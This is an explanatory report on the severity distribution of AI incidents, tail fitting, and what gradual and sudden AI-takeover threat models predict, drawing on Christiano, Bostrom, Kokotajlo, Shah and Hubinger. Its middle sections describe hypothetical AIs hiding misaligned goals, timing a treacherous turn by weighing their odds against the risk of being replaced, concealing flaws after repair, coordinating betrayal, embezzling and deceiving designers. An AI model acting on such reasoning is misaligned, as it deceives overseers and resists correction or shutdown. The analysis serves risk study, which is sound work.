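# The severity distribution of AI incidents and whether a catastrophe would lie on the same tail

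## Severity, heavy tails and what counts as a catastrophe

The severity distribution of AI incidents describes how often incidents of different severity happen. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, and its severity is the size of that harm on some stated scale, such as deaths, money lost or people affected. Researchers have estimated similar distributions for earthquakes, wars, blackouts and industrial accidents, often to find out how much they can learn from past events about a worse one that has not happened yet.

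By 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held over 1,000 cases of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, describes harms of differing severity. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits. If the whole record consisted of many small harms and a few deaths, would it give any information about the chance of an event that kills thousands?

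That depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger, and on whether large and small incidents have the same causes.

### How fast the tail falls

Take all the incidents on record and work out what share of them were worse than some size x. That share is the survival function, S(x). If 1,000 incidents each killed someone and 100 of them killed more than ten people, S(10) is 0.1. The curve starts at 1 for the smallest incidents and falls towards zero as x grows, and its far end is the tail. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large events are rare but not negligible. (Usage varies. Sornette (2007), in *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems*, keeps the phrase for the more extreme cases.)

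The best-known heavy tail is the power law. If the smallest severity counted is one death, a power law has S(x) = x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. A smaller a means a heavier tail. On a plot with logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten, a power law is a straight line with slope −a. Real data rarely follow the line all the way, and the definition of the power-law class in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) only requires the curve to approach x^(−a) at large x. Like many physicists, Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, quotes the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1, so Newman's 2 is a = 1.

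When a = 1, incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in severity. Out of 1,000 incidents that each killed at least one person, about 100 should have killed ten or more, about ten should have killed 100 or more, and about one should have killed 1,000 or more. The table gives the expected counts for this case and a few others. The last column uses an exponential tail, with its rate chosen to give the same count as a = 1 at ten or more deaths.

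| Deaths, at least | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 158 | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 1 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.03 | effectively 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.001 | effectively 0 |

The a = 1 and exponential columns could be hard to tell apart using only incidents with fewer than ten deaths, but at 100 deaths they differ by a factor of a billion. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating the risks of frontier AI, uses the exponential as one of the simplest models for the loss from a single event. Under that model, a loss a hundred times the average is practically impossible.

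The same contrast appears in the size of the worst incident we should expect. Newman estimates that the largest of n incidents should be roughly the size x at which S(x) equals 1/n, because one incident in n exceeds that size. For a power law, this gives x = n^(1/a). With a = 1, the worst of 1,000 incidents kills about 1,000 people and the worst of 10,000 kills about 10,000. With a = 0.8, the worst of 1,000 kills about 5,600. With an exponential tail, the largest value grows only with the logarithm of n, as Bouchaud and Potters show in *Theory of Financial Risk*. In the table's exponential case, the worst of 1,000 incidents kills about 28 people and the worst of a million kills about 55.

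Trout and colleagues see the rise from refund errors to wrongful-death suits as a sign that tails are thickening, and warn that AI losses could become heavy-tailed. But more incidents would also make the worst case on record larger, even if the distribution stayed the same. Their index of frontier AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, even as incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. With a = 1, doubling the number of incidents doubles the expected size of the worst one. A few doublings would not explain a rise from the price of one air fare to tens of millions of dollars, so something else may well have changed, most obviously the jobs people give to AI. Still, a few well-known cases are not a representative sample of losses, so the trend in the worst of them is weak evidence about the shape of the tail.

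The average severity is infinite when a is 1 or less. In the a = 1 example, about 900 incidents kill between one and ten people each, and together they kill about 2,300. The 90 or so incidents that kill between ten and 100 also kill about 2,300 in total, as do the nine that kill between 100 and 1,000. Every further tenfold band adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit. If a is below 1, each band adds more than the last. The average is finite only when a is above 1, because each band then adds less than the one before.

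Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive. If the a = 1 line ran straight up to eight billion deaths and stopped there, the average would be about 23 deaths per incident, and about 70% of that would come from events that kill more than 1,000 people. A record of 1,000 incidents would contain about one such event, or none, so the recorded average is a poor guide to the true average. This is a practical problem for insurers. Trout and colleagues point out that once a single loss can dwarf all the others, selling more policies increases an insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than its premium income.

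### One tail or two populations

All of this assumes the one-tail model, in which small incidents and catastrophes come from the same distribution, so a curve fitted to the small ones can be extended to the large ones. The model does not necessarily imply a high rate of catastrophes, because if the tail is exponential, extending it gives a rate of practically zero.

In the two-population model, catastrophes come from a separate process, whose rate cannot be estimated from ordinary incidents. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies a version of this model to a warehouse robot. The robot's picking time usually comes from a distribution that engineers know from ordinary machinery, but with a small probability ε it comes from a different, heavy-tailed distribution of extreme failures. Perrier suggests that experts choose ε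 by judgement and revise it as data come in. That is reasonable, but the ordinary picking times cannot be used to determine ε.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), also by Perrier, presents a starker version. A control parameter of an AI system, perhaps its computing power or its degree of autonomy, fluctuates near a critical value. The loss is zero or small below that value, but above it the system jumps to a new state and the loss is very large. Perrier does not fit this toy model to any incidents.

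On logarithmic axes, a one-tail power law is a straight line from one death to thousands. The two-population model gives a line that falls, flattens, and then falls again at much higher death tolls. The height of the flat section is the share of incidents that come from the catastrophic process. Its length is the gap between the largest ordinary incidents and the smallest catastrophes.

A short record will usually miss the flat part of the severity curve. Suppose ordinary incidents follow a power law with a = 2, and one incident in 10,000 comes from a separate process that always kills at least 10,000 people. The curve then falls until about 100 deaths and is flat from there to 10,000. An analyst with 1,000 incidents has about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe. An analyst who sees none would extend the straight line and estimate the chance that an incident kills at least 10,000 people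 at one in 100 million, when it is actually one in 10,000.

Extrapolation can also overestimate extreme events. Sornette stresses that most real distributions with a power-law shape keep it only over a finite range of sizes. The areas of wildfires on US federal land span six powers of ten, and Newman suggests that they may follow a power law only up to a point, after which the curve drops off exponentially. If so, a power law fitted to the smaller fires would predict giant fires that don't happen.

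Looking at a plot does little to show whether data follow a power law. The usual line-fitting does not test this either, so Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) developed formal tests in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Sornette calls an event that stands clear above the line that fits the other events a "dragon king" and takes it as a sign of a different mechanism.

### What counts as a catastrophe

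How far the severity distribution has to be extrapolated depends on what counts as a catastrophe. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This report uses "catastrophe" to mean harm on that scale. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed almost 3,000 people and cost the United States roughly $150 billion in 2026 money, according to the figure Trout and colleagues use. They would qualify by the number of deaths, but their economic damage falls somewhat short of the threshold.

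An incident with a single death is between three and four powers of ten below this threshold. The gap is slightly larger in money. Trout and colleagues think some current wrongful-death suits could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each, which is four or five powers of ten below the monetary threshold of hundreds of billions.

Other thresholds are very different. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet such laws, uses nearly the same numbers and notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves "catastrophic" for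 harms that affect about 10% of the world's population, or some 800 million people. These thresholds for the number of people harmed span about seven orders of magnitude.

The choice of threshold changes how hard the question is. With a = 1, a record of 1,000 fatal incidents should include about 20 that killed 50 people or more, but only one that killed 1,000 or more. An analyst could therefore more or less count catastrophes as California defines them, but would have to start extrapolating at about OpenAI's threshold. That threshold may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical capability levels described there.

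### How the scale changes the shape

Deaths and dollar losses, the two measures in OpenAI's definition, may have different tails. Suppose the money lost in a disaster grows as the square of the number killed, because big disasters also stop trade. A disaster with ten times the deaths then has a hundred times the dollar loss. If deaths follow a power law, dollar losses do too, but with half the exponent. An exponent of a = 1.5 for deaths becomes a = 0.75 for dollars, so the average number of deaths is finite but the average dollar loss is infinite. The square is invented for illustration, but it is plausible that economic disruption makes losses grow faster than deaths. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover.

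A logarithmic scale can make a heavy tail look thin. The Richter magnitude of an earthquake is the logarithm of how far the ground moves, so a power law in ground motion becomes an exponential distribution in magnitude. Scoring AI incidents from 1 to 5, with each level representing roughly ten times the harm of the level below, has the same effect.

Dividing by population can change the ranking of events. Newman plots wars by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought. By that measure, the worst war between 1816 and 1980 was the Paraguay–Bolivia war of 1932–1935, at 382, compared with 142 for the First World War and 106 for the Second.

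Most AI incidents kill nobody, and zero cannot be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so fitting a tail to death counts excludes most of the record. Counting people affected keeps more of the record, but it ranks a trivial fault in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users above a fatal crash.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. If the same flaw in one model contributes to thirty deaths in thirty households, an analyst can record thirty incidents of severity 1 or one incident of severity 30, and the second choice gives a heavier tail. This will come up often, because Trout and colleagues count three companies as suppliers of the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They advise insurers to specify in their contracts which losses count as one event.

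Loss of control has no natural unit. OpenAI describes it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sorts the risk into tiers by what a model can do, not by the number of victims. If an agent escapes its developer's controls for an hour and harms no one, the incident counts as zero deaths and close to zero dollars in damage. Whether it should rank as harmless or close to catastrophic depends on what one thinks such an escape would lead to in a more capable system.

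## What gradual and sudden threat models predict about incidents

People with different threat models, or accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, should worry to different degrees about an AI agent that escapes for an hour and harms no one. In gradual threat models, harm builds up over years, through many failures or through trends that nobody reverses. In sudden ones, an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to take power, and then takes it in a single move. Gradual accounts roughly imply the one-tail model and sudden accounts the two-population model, but the best-known gradual account allows for a gap before the catastrophe, and the best-known sudden account includes many small accidents.

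### Catastrophe by accumulation

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described two scenarios in the 2019 post *What failure looks like*. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever is easy to measure. A company can train a system to raise profits and a police force can train one to reduce complaints, but it is much harder to measure whether customers are better off or citizens are safer. For a while, people notice when pursuing a measure causes harm, and correct the problem. Then the systems become too complex for people to do this. Profits come more and more from manipulating customers, and complaints fall because the police suppress them. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong.

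Very little of this harm would be recorded as incidents. Incident databases list events with a date and a victim, but when a company misleads ten million customers slightly more each year, there is no specific date or identifiable victim to record. If Christiano's first story is right, the severity distribution could look unremarkable throughout, and the evidence of harm would be in social and economic statistics.

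Christiano's other story is about AI systems that seek influence. Training might produce them by accident, since a system that seeks influence has a reason to do well in training. At first they are mostly useful, though now and then one fails badly. Christiano imagines an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law-enforcement system that starts seizing resources to defend itself against a shutdown. Meanwhile people automate more and more work, until they could no longer recover if many systems failed together. Such a failure might begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail under the shock and make it worse. This puts more systems in conditions unlike their training, and they fail too. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.

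This threat model is the closest to a single heavy tail. Large failures start the same way as small ones but spread further, and such cascades can produce a power law. But growing dependence on automation lets failures spread further each year, so a curve fitted to the past decade would underestimate the severity of failures in the next. Christiano also describes the final loss of control as a rapid phase transition, which would not be a smooth extension of earlier failures.

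In the 2024 paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds through many smaller disruptions, including manipulation, cyberattacks and economic instability, which interact and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

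The trigger does not have to be unusual. Suppose a society can absorb any shock smaller than 100 on some scale, and each year's disruptions lower that limit by five. After 17 years the limit is 15, and a shock of 20 is too much, even if shocks of that size have happened many times before. The severity distribution of the shocks need not have changed. The outcome in this example depends on how many disruptions there are and whether society recovers from each one, and a plot of severity shows neither.

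### Why a strategic AI would leave a gap

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the central event of the sudden accounts the "treacherous turn". An AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom expects incidents before that. In the book's scenario, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators trace both to errors of judgement by the AIs in control. Until the turn, smarter systems do make fewer such errors, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer.

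A falling incident rate is therefore not evidence against Bostrom's account. Trout and colleagues found that incidents per unit of use fell, which fits his scenario as well as it fits a reassuring one.

The argument that a strategic AI would produce a gap goes like this:

1. The AI has goals that its developers would change if they knew about them, and it understands this.
2. A failed takeover would expose those goals. The developers would shut the AI down or retrain it, and it would lose its chance.
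3. Waiting is cheap as long as the AI seems to behave well, and its chance of success rises as it gains capability, trust and access.
4. So it does not try until it expects to succeed.
5. Failed attempts are therefore rare, and these are the events that would otherwise fill much of the space between small accidents and catastrophe.

Much depends on step 3. Suppose the AI's chance of a successful takeover, p, rises by five percentage points a month and reaches 100% after 20 months. Each month, developers may also replace the AI with one that does not share its goals, with probability h. Waiting another month is worthwhile if (p + 0.05)(1 − h) is greater than p. If h is 1%, this is true until p reaches 100%, so the AI waits until it is sure to win. If h is 10%, it stops waiting when p reaches 45%. If h is 20%, it attempts a takeover when p is only 20%, and four out of five such attempts fail.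 Capability grows at the same steady rate in all three cases, so in this example whether there is a gap depends entirely on the AI's monthly risk of being replaced.

Bostrom considers an AI that would lose almost nothing even if it were certain to be shut down. If it expects its developers to give the next system similar goals, it may not mind being replaced. It might even malfunction on purpose in some interesting way, so that the incident misleads the engineers who study it into thinking they have learned something and trusting the next system more.

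Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a related argument about learning from failures in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone, engineers can study its failures and correct them. Once it is strong enough, a failure leaves nobody to correct it. Engineers have to develop their methods on weaker systems, but the methods must work the first time engineers use them on a system that could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly cannot repair after launch.

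This argument predicts a gap only if we also assume that AIs wait until they can take over. Without that assumption, weaker AIs could kill hundreds of people first without contradicting it. The argument also implies that a long record of failures, each one studied and fixed, may be weak evidence about the first AI that can take over.

### How much room there is for a failed attempt

A warning shot is an AI failure serious and clear enough to change beliefs or policy but short of catastrophe, and a failed takeover would be the clearest kind. The explainer *What is a "warning shot"?* gives the example of an AI with human-level intelligence that tries to take over a data centre and fails before it can do much harm. It traces the term's use in AI safety to Christiano's 2019 post.

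In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, doubted that anything like this would happen. He argued that there is only a narrow range of capability between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one "too smart to fail at takeover if it tried". He thought an AI in that range would probably realize this and wait. The most likely exception, he thought, was an AI with so little to gain from waiting that it would gamble on a 1% chance of success. He put the probability of something like that at about 5%.

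Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who dismiss existential risk from AI. Christiano replied under the post that this bar was so high that there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk, and guessed that even COVID-19 would not count as one for pandemics. With a more ordinary bar, Christiano expected plenty of warning shots, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening their users, and AI soldiers deserting. Christiano expected such failures to be a small share of what AI systems did, but thought one would occasionally make headlines.

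Christiano also asked whether the narrow range existed for humans. It might if the test is taking over a country, but many people who could never do that can still kill a lot of people. Kokotajlo agreed that plenty of humans are able and willing to do evil things, and that if such acts count as warning shots, the range is not narrow for humans or for AI. Kokotajlo also conceded that the definition unfairly considered only single events, since a series of minor ones could persuade sceptics just as well and was much more likely.

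So by the end they disagreed less about what AIs would do than about how bad an event had to be to count. That is a substantial concession about the severity distribution, because if AIs embezzle and desert before doing something worse, there will be incidents of middling severity even if no AI ever attempts a takeover and fails.

A narrow range of capability can still take years to cross, and thousands of systems might be inside it at once. Failed attempts would be avoided only if nearly all of them judged their chances correctly and held back, and there are reasons to expect mistakes.

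AI systems have uneven abilities, so a model can be excellent at breaking into computers and poor at judging whether it will get away with it. One reply to Kokotajlo described a hypothetical AI that tries to take over the world without realizing that unplugging the machine it runs on would stop it. If many different systems each estimate their own chances of success with some error, the first to attempt a takeover is likely to be one that has badly overestimated its chances, even if the typical system is well calibrated.

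Rivalry with other AIs and the prospect of retraining raise h in the calculation above, which makes waiting less attractive. If an AI expects developers to change its goals next month, or a rival AI to move first, it may act now despite poor odds of success because it expects to have no chance later.

Rivals can also make a takeover attempt harder. Joe Carlsmith's 2024 post *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* separates situations in which one AI could take over alone from those in which several AIs would have to coordinate. Carlsmith thinks people can avoid the first kind by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each system, but that the second kind is harder to avoid, because other AIs would probably help keep any one system in check. A plot that needs several AIs can fail if one of them refuses or informs on the others, but this safeguard is lost if they all want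 the same thing.

### The mutiny analogy

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, argued in a 2020 post, *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, that advanced AIs will probably have much the same goals. He reasoned that training an advanced AI will cost far more than running one, so most organizations will use copies of an existing system instead of building their own. Those that do build a competitor will mostly copy the method that worked. He concluded that the AIs in use will be either nearly all aligned with human intentions or nearly all misaligned. If they are misaligned and hide it, they can coordinate, wait for the best moment and all act against humans at once. A warning shot, meaning a smaller incident that exposes the deception first, is then unlikely.

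Kokotajlo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had the longest argument in the comments on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. Christiano comes up in it only as someone who, as Kokotajlo understood it, took failed takeovers seriously.

Shah objected that Hubinger was assuming a discontinuity, in which AI systems collectively jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a perfectly coordinated betrayal. If their abilities grow smoothly, Shah argued, a warning could come in several ways. An incompetent AI might do something obviously bad. A misaligned AI might get caught, or, if its developers are about to replace it, might try a plan it knows is unlikely to work. A person or another AI might expose it. Shah thought similarity between the AIs made only the last of these less likely.

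Hubinger disagreed on two of them, arguing that a coordinated betrayal is harder to bungle and that an AI loses less by being replaced if its successor is likely to share its goals. In the calculation, that similarity lowers the effective h even when developers replace their models every few months.

Kokotajlo replied to Shah that an AI's first takeover attempt could succeed without any discontinuity in its abilities. An AI could get steadily better at taking over the world, at deceiving people, and at knowing whether it can take over yet. If it becomes good at deception and at judging its own readiness before it is able to take over, it will know not to try too early, and its first attempt will succeed.

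Shah replied that, by the same reasoning, no human would ever deceive another until able to take over the world. People often deceive each other for smaller gains, and Shah saw no reason why AIs wouldn't. An AI might, for instance, trick a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money. Kokotajlo doubted that this would usually benefit the AI, since the victim would try to recover the money or at least shut the AI down. Kokotajlo compared the situation to that of a captain who suspects that the crew may mutiny. The captain probably won't see a failed mutiny first, because mutinous sailors know to keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. The change is still gradual, with morale sinking a little each week and the plotters slowly gaining support until they take the ship.

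Shah agreed that there might be no failed AI takeover attempt before a successful one. But Shah did not think this mattered much for predicting the future, because the warnings Shah had in mind were smaller.

The analogy establishes Kokotajlo's point that smooth growth in capability does not guarantee a failed takeover before a successful one, but it does not cover lesser offences. A crew keeping quiet about a mutiny may still include sailors who steal or desert, and a plot can fail because somebody talks. How often somebody talks depends on how much the plotters have in common, so Hubinger's claim about similarity matters more to the prediction than the speed of AI progress does.

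Shah also gave probabilities for warning shots of different sizes, assuming that capability grows smoothly and that AIs able to do each level of damage are already doing a significant amount of work before anyone has solved the problem in practice.

- 95% for deception with some real damage, mostly to reputation and trust. One example is a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object.
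- 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as an AI that embezzles from the company it runs.
- 60% for a major event, such as an AI that blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from everyone, including its designers.
- 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world.

These are the chances that at least one such event happens, so they are not a survival function, but they fall gradually, with no gap below the level of a takeover attempt. Hubinger's default expectation was no warning shot for deception, meaning no obvious, real-world harm from a deployed model that was trying to evade detection. The agent incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 come closest to testing that forecast.

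Part of the dispute was again about definitions. Shah was willing to count laboratory failures as warning shots, including the case of a game-playing AI that was supposed to race a boat but exploited a badly chosen reward instead. Kokotajlo had been thinking of events that killed someone or cost millions of dollars. He moved towards Shah's usage because Shah talked to more AI experts, and so towards a higher probability of warning shots. An incident database would mostly match Kokotajlo's original usage, because a failure that developers catch in training harms nobody.

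### What happens when developers fix the failures they can see

Developers fix the failures they notice, which could create a gap in the record even if there was none to begin with. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Christiano gave only about a 10–20% chance to a future in which all AIs share the aim of taking over. Christiano thought it much more likely that people would gradually eliminate every other kind of failure and be left with those caused by patient, treacherous AIs. *What failure looks like* already warns that if people do well at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized warning shots at all.

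Suppose 1,000 AI systems have a dangerous flaw. The flaw shows up early as minor misbehaviour in 900 of them, and the other 100 hide it. Each year developers repair 90% of the systems whose flaw is visible. After two years, nine visible flaws and 100 hidden ones remain. Minor misbehaviour has fallen by 99%, while the number of systems that could cause a catastrophe has not changed. If one repair in 20 only teaches a system to conceal its flaw, the number of hidden flaws rises to about 145 in those two years.

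That example assumes the two kinds of flaw have separate causes. If the same defect in training produces both, developers who trace the visible flaws to that defect and remove it would also protect against the hidden flaws. This protection depends on their fixing the defect itself rather than only its visible effects.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the discouraging example of Sydney, the chatbot persona that Microsoft released with its Bing search engine in 2023. Sydney threatened some users, and Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, treated this as a bug that was easy to patch. The patches fixed nothing fundamental, but people got used to Sydney and began to treat it as a joke. This is one case, and a chatbot that could not carry out its threats was unlikely to frighten many people. The case still shows that a company can patch a visible problem without learning much about its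 cause.

In Christiano's cascade story, fixing small failures helps more directly. Every large failure starts as a small one, so fewer small failures mean fewer chances for one to spread. But greater reliability also encourages people to automate more, and if they do, each remaining breakdown can spread further.

### Where the predictions differ

Middle-sized events are a weaker test of the gradual and sudden accounts than they seem, because even if a strategic AI would avoid failed takeovers, careless AIs and criminals using AI could still cause accidents and attacks of every size. A crash that kills 200 people because an AI misread a sensor would not count against Bostrom's argument, but an AI caught halfway through a bid for power would count against its strict form, under which the AI should have waited.

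The absence of medium-sized incidents would also be ambiguous evidence. Christiano's gradual account allows for it if developers are good at fixing small failures, and it could also happen by chance. If the tail exponent a is 1, there is a one in ten chance that the first event to kill more than 1,000 people comes before any that kills between 100 and 1,000.

Under most of the accounts, the largest event on record should grow as people use more AI, and a heavy tail makes it grow in jumps. With a = 1, half of all new records are at least twice the old record, and one in ten is at least ten times as large. A single big jump is therefore not enough to show that a separate process caused it.

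The table splits the gradual accounts in two, because slow trends and spreading failures leave such different records.

| | Gradual: failures that spread | Gradual: slow trends | Sudden: a strategic AI | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small incidents | Many | Possibly few, and they miss most of the harm | Many, from ordinary errors | Yes for spreading failures and a strategic AI |
| Shape of the severity distribution | One heavy tail, which gets heavier as dependence on AI grows | Unremarkable, because most of the harm never becomes an incident | A tail of ordinary accidents, then a gap, then catastrophe | No, but a short record may not show the difference |
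| Growth of the largest event | Repeated new records, some of them much larger than the last | Little | Ordinary growth, then one jump to catastrophe | Yes for spreading failures and a strategic AI, until the jump |
| Middle-sized events | Expected, unless developers stop nearly all failures early | Few | Few or no failed takeovers, but accidents and misuse continue | Partly: all three allow for few |
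| Effect of fixing small failures | Fewer events of every size, unless people respond by depending more on AI | Helps for a while, until the systems are too complex to correct | Fewer incidents, with the chance of catastrophe unchanged or higher | Yes on fewer small incidents at first, no on the chance of catastrophe |

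## Fitting a tail to wars and terrorist attacks

Wars and terrorist attacks are the best-studied human-caused events for which one tail seems to cover both the small and the very large. In about 1940, the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began collecting data on killings, eventually covering about 1820 to 1950 and ranging from single murders to the two World Wars. He gave each a magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths. The frequency of wars fell with size roughly as a power law, and wars broke out at random at a steady average rate.

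*Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002) reports that the World Wars account for about 36 million deaths in Richardson's data, or 60% of the total. Killings with one to three victims account for another 9.7 million, and everything in between for less than a quarter of the total. A single power law cannot produce this pattern, because the deaths in each tenfold size band would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level. Richardson partly guessed the figures for the smaller killings, but later analysts have also found a power law only above some minimum size, which they first have to find.

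### How to fit and test a tail

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* sets out a procedure that many later studies of conflict follow.

1. **Choose the threshold, x_min.** Try each observed size in turn, fit a power law to the events at or above it, and measure the largest vertical gap between the fitted survival function and the observed one. Keep the threshold that gives the smallest gap. A threshold that is too low lets in events that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high throws away good data.
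2. **Estimate the tail exponent by maximum likelihood**, which means choosing the a that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n events at or above the threshold, with sizes x₁ to xₙ, the answer is a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min), with a standard error of about a/√n.
3. **Test the fit by simulation.** Generate a few thousand artificial data sets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. Fit each one from scratch, and count how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real data do from theirs. If that share, the p-value, is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
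4. **Compare the power law with rivals.** Calculate how probable the data are under each model and take the logarithm of the ratio. Its sign shows which model fits better, and a further test shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

To illustrate the formula in step 2, suppose five wars killed 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 200,000 and one million people, and the threshold is 10,000. The logarithms add up to 9.9, so a is 5/9.9, or about 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.23. Because the formula uses logarithms, even a huge event has limited influence on the estimate. If the largest war had killed ten million instead of one million, a would fall to about 0.41. In practice, five wars are far too few, and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman suggest at least about 50.

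The main alternatives to a power law in step 4 are the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and the stretched exponential, in which S(x) falls as exp(−λx^β) with β below 1. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but they can closely resemble a power law over a wide range of sizes.

A straight-looking line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence of a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. Samples of that size also usually passed the simulation test for a power law, whichever distribution they came from. Fitting a line through the points can also give a badly wrong exponent. When they drew 10,000 values from a power law with a = 1.5 and fitted lines to histograms of them, they got exponents between about 0.2 and 0.5, and the error bars did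 not reveal the problem.

They then applied the full procedure to 24 data sets that people had claimed followed power laws. Seven failed the simulation test, including earthquakes and the wildfires that Newman had doubted. The word frequencies in *Moby Dick* were the only data set that passed and that the power law fitted better than every alternative. Wars and terrorist attacks passed, and the exponential fitted both significantly worse than the power law did, but the lognormal and the stretched exponential remained plausible.

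### The generalized Pareto distribution

Another approach models how far events exceed a high threshold u. In the generalized Pareto distribution, the share of these excesses larger than w is (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the far tail is a power law with a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and if ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event.

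People use this formula because of a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, which shows that for a large class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow it, whatever the distribution looks like below the threshold. An analyst can therefore estimate ξ from the data without deciding beforehand whether the tail is heavy. Raising the threshold further provides a check, since it should change σ but leave ξ the same.

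The theorem does not specify how high the threshold must be. In the earlier two-population example, the threshold would have to be above 10,000 deaths, but an analyst with data on only ordinary incidents could find a steady ξ at a much lower threshold and pass the check.

### An attack as large as 11 September

The RAND-MIPT terrorism database records 2,749 deaths in New York from the attack of 11 September 2001. The next-largest attack in the database, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, killed about 500 people. Because of this gap, the 2001 attack looks at first like an event from a separate population.

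Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, calculated the chance that at least one attack from 1968 to 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more, as the New York attack did. They took the database's 13,274 deadly attacks from those 40 years and removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the fit. They then drew 10,000 random samples with replacement from the rest, fitted a tail to each sample, calculated the chance from each fit, and averaged the results. The power law had a density exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1 for attacks with ten or more deaths, so a = 1.4.

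| Tail model | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Power law, threshold fixed at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen afresh for each sample | 35% | 18–67% |

With the threshold fixed, the power law implies that about one deadly attack in 37,000 is this large, and the lognormal implies about one in 111,000. Under either model, the attack was unlikely but not extremely so. The gap between it and the second-largest attack is not very unusual either, because in a power law with a = 1.4, the largest event is at least 5.5 times the size of the second largest about 9% of the time.

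The range of 11–35% probably understates the uncertainty. When Clauset and Woodard fitted only international attacks, 12% of the record, they found a much heavier tail (a = 0.93) and a 48% chance of an attack this large. When they fitted each type of weapon separately and combined the results, they got 56%. The chance of an international attack this large cannot exceed the chance of any attack this large, so these models are inconsistent with one another, although their intervals overlap. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that several published responses to the article questioned the choice of tail model and the assumption that attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

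Clauset and Woodard concluded that large attacks may come from much the same processes as small ones. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, that there is no reason to assume a separate process, because a second process that produced one enormous attack every few decades would have left almost the same data. They also got similar estimates using only attacks from before 2001, which is better evidence for a single tail. An analyst in 1998 could have known that an attack on the scale of September 11 was a realistic possibility, even though the record contained nothing like it.

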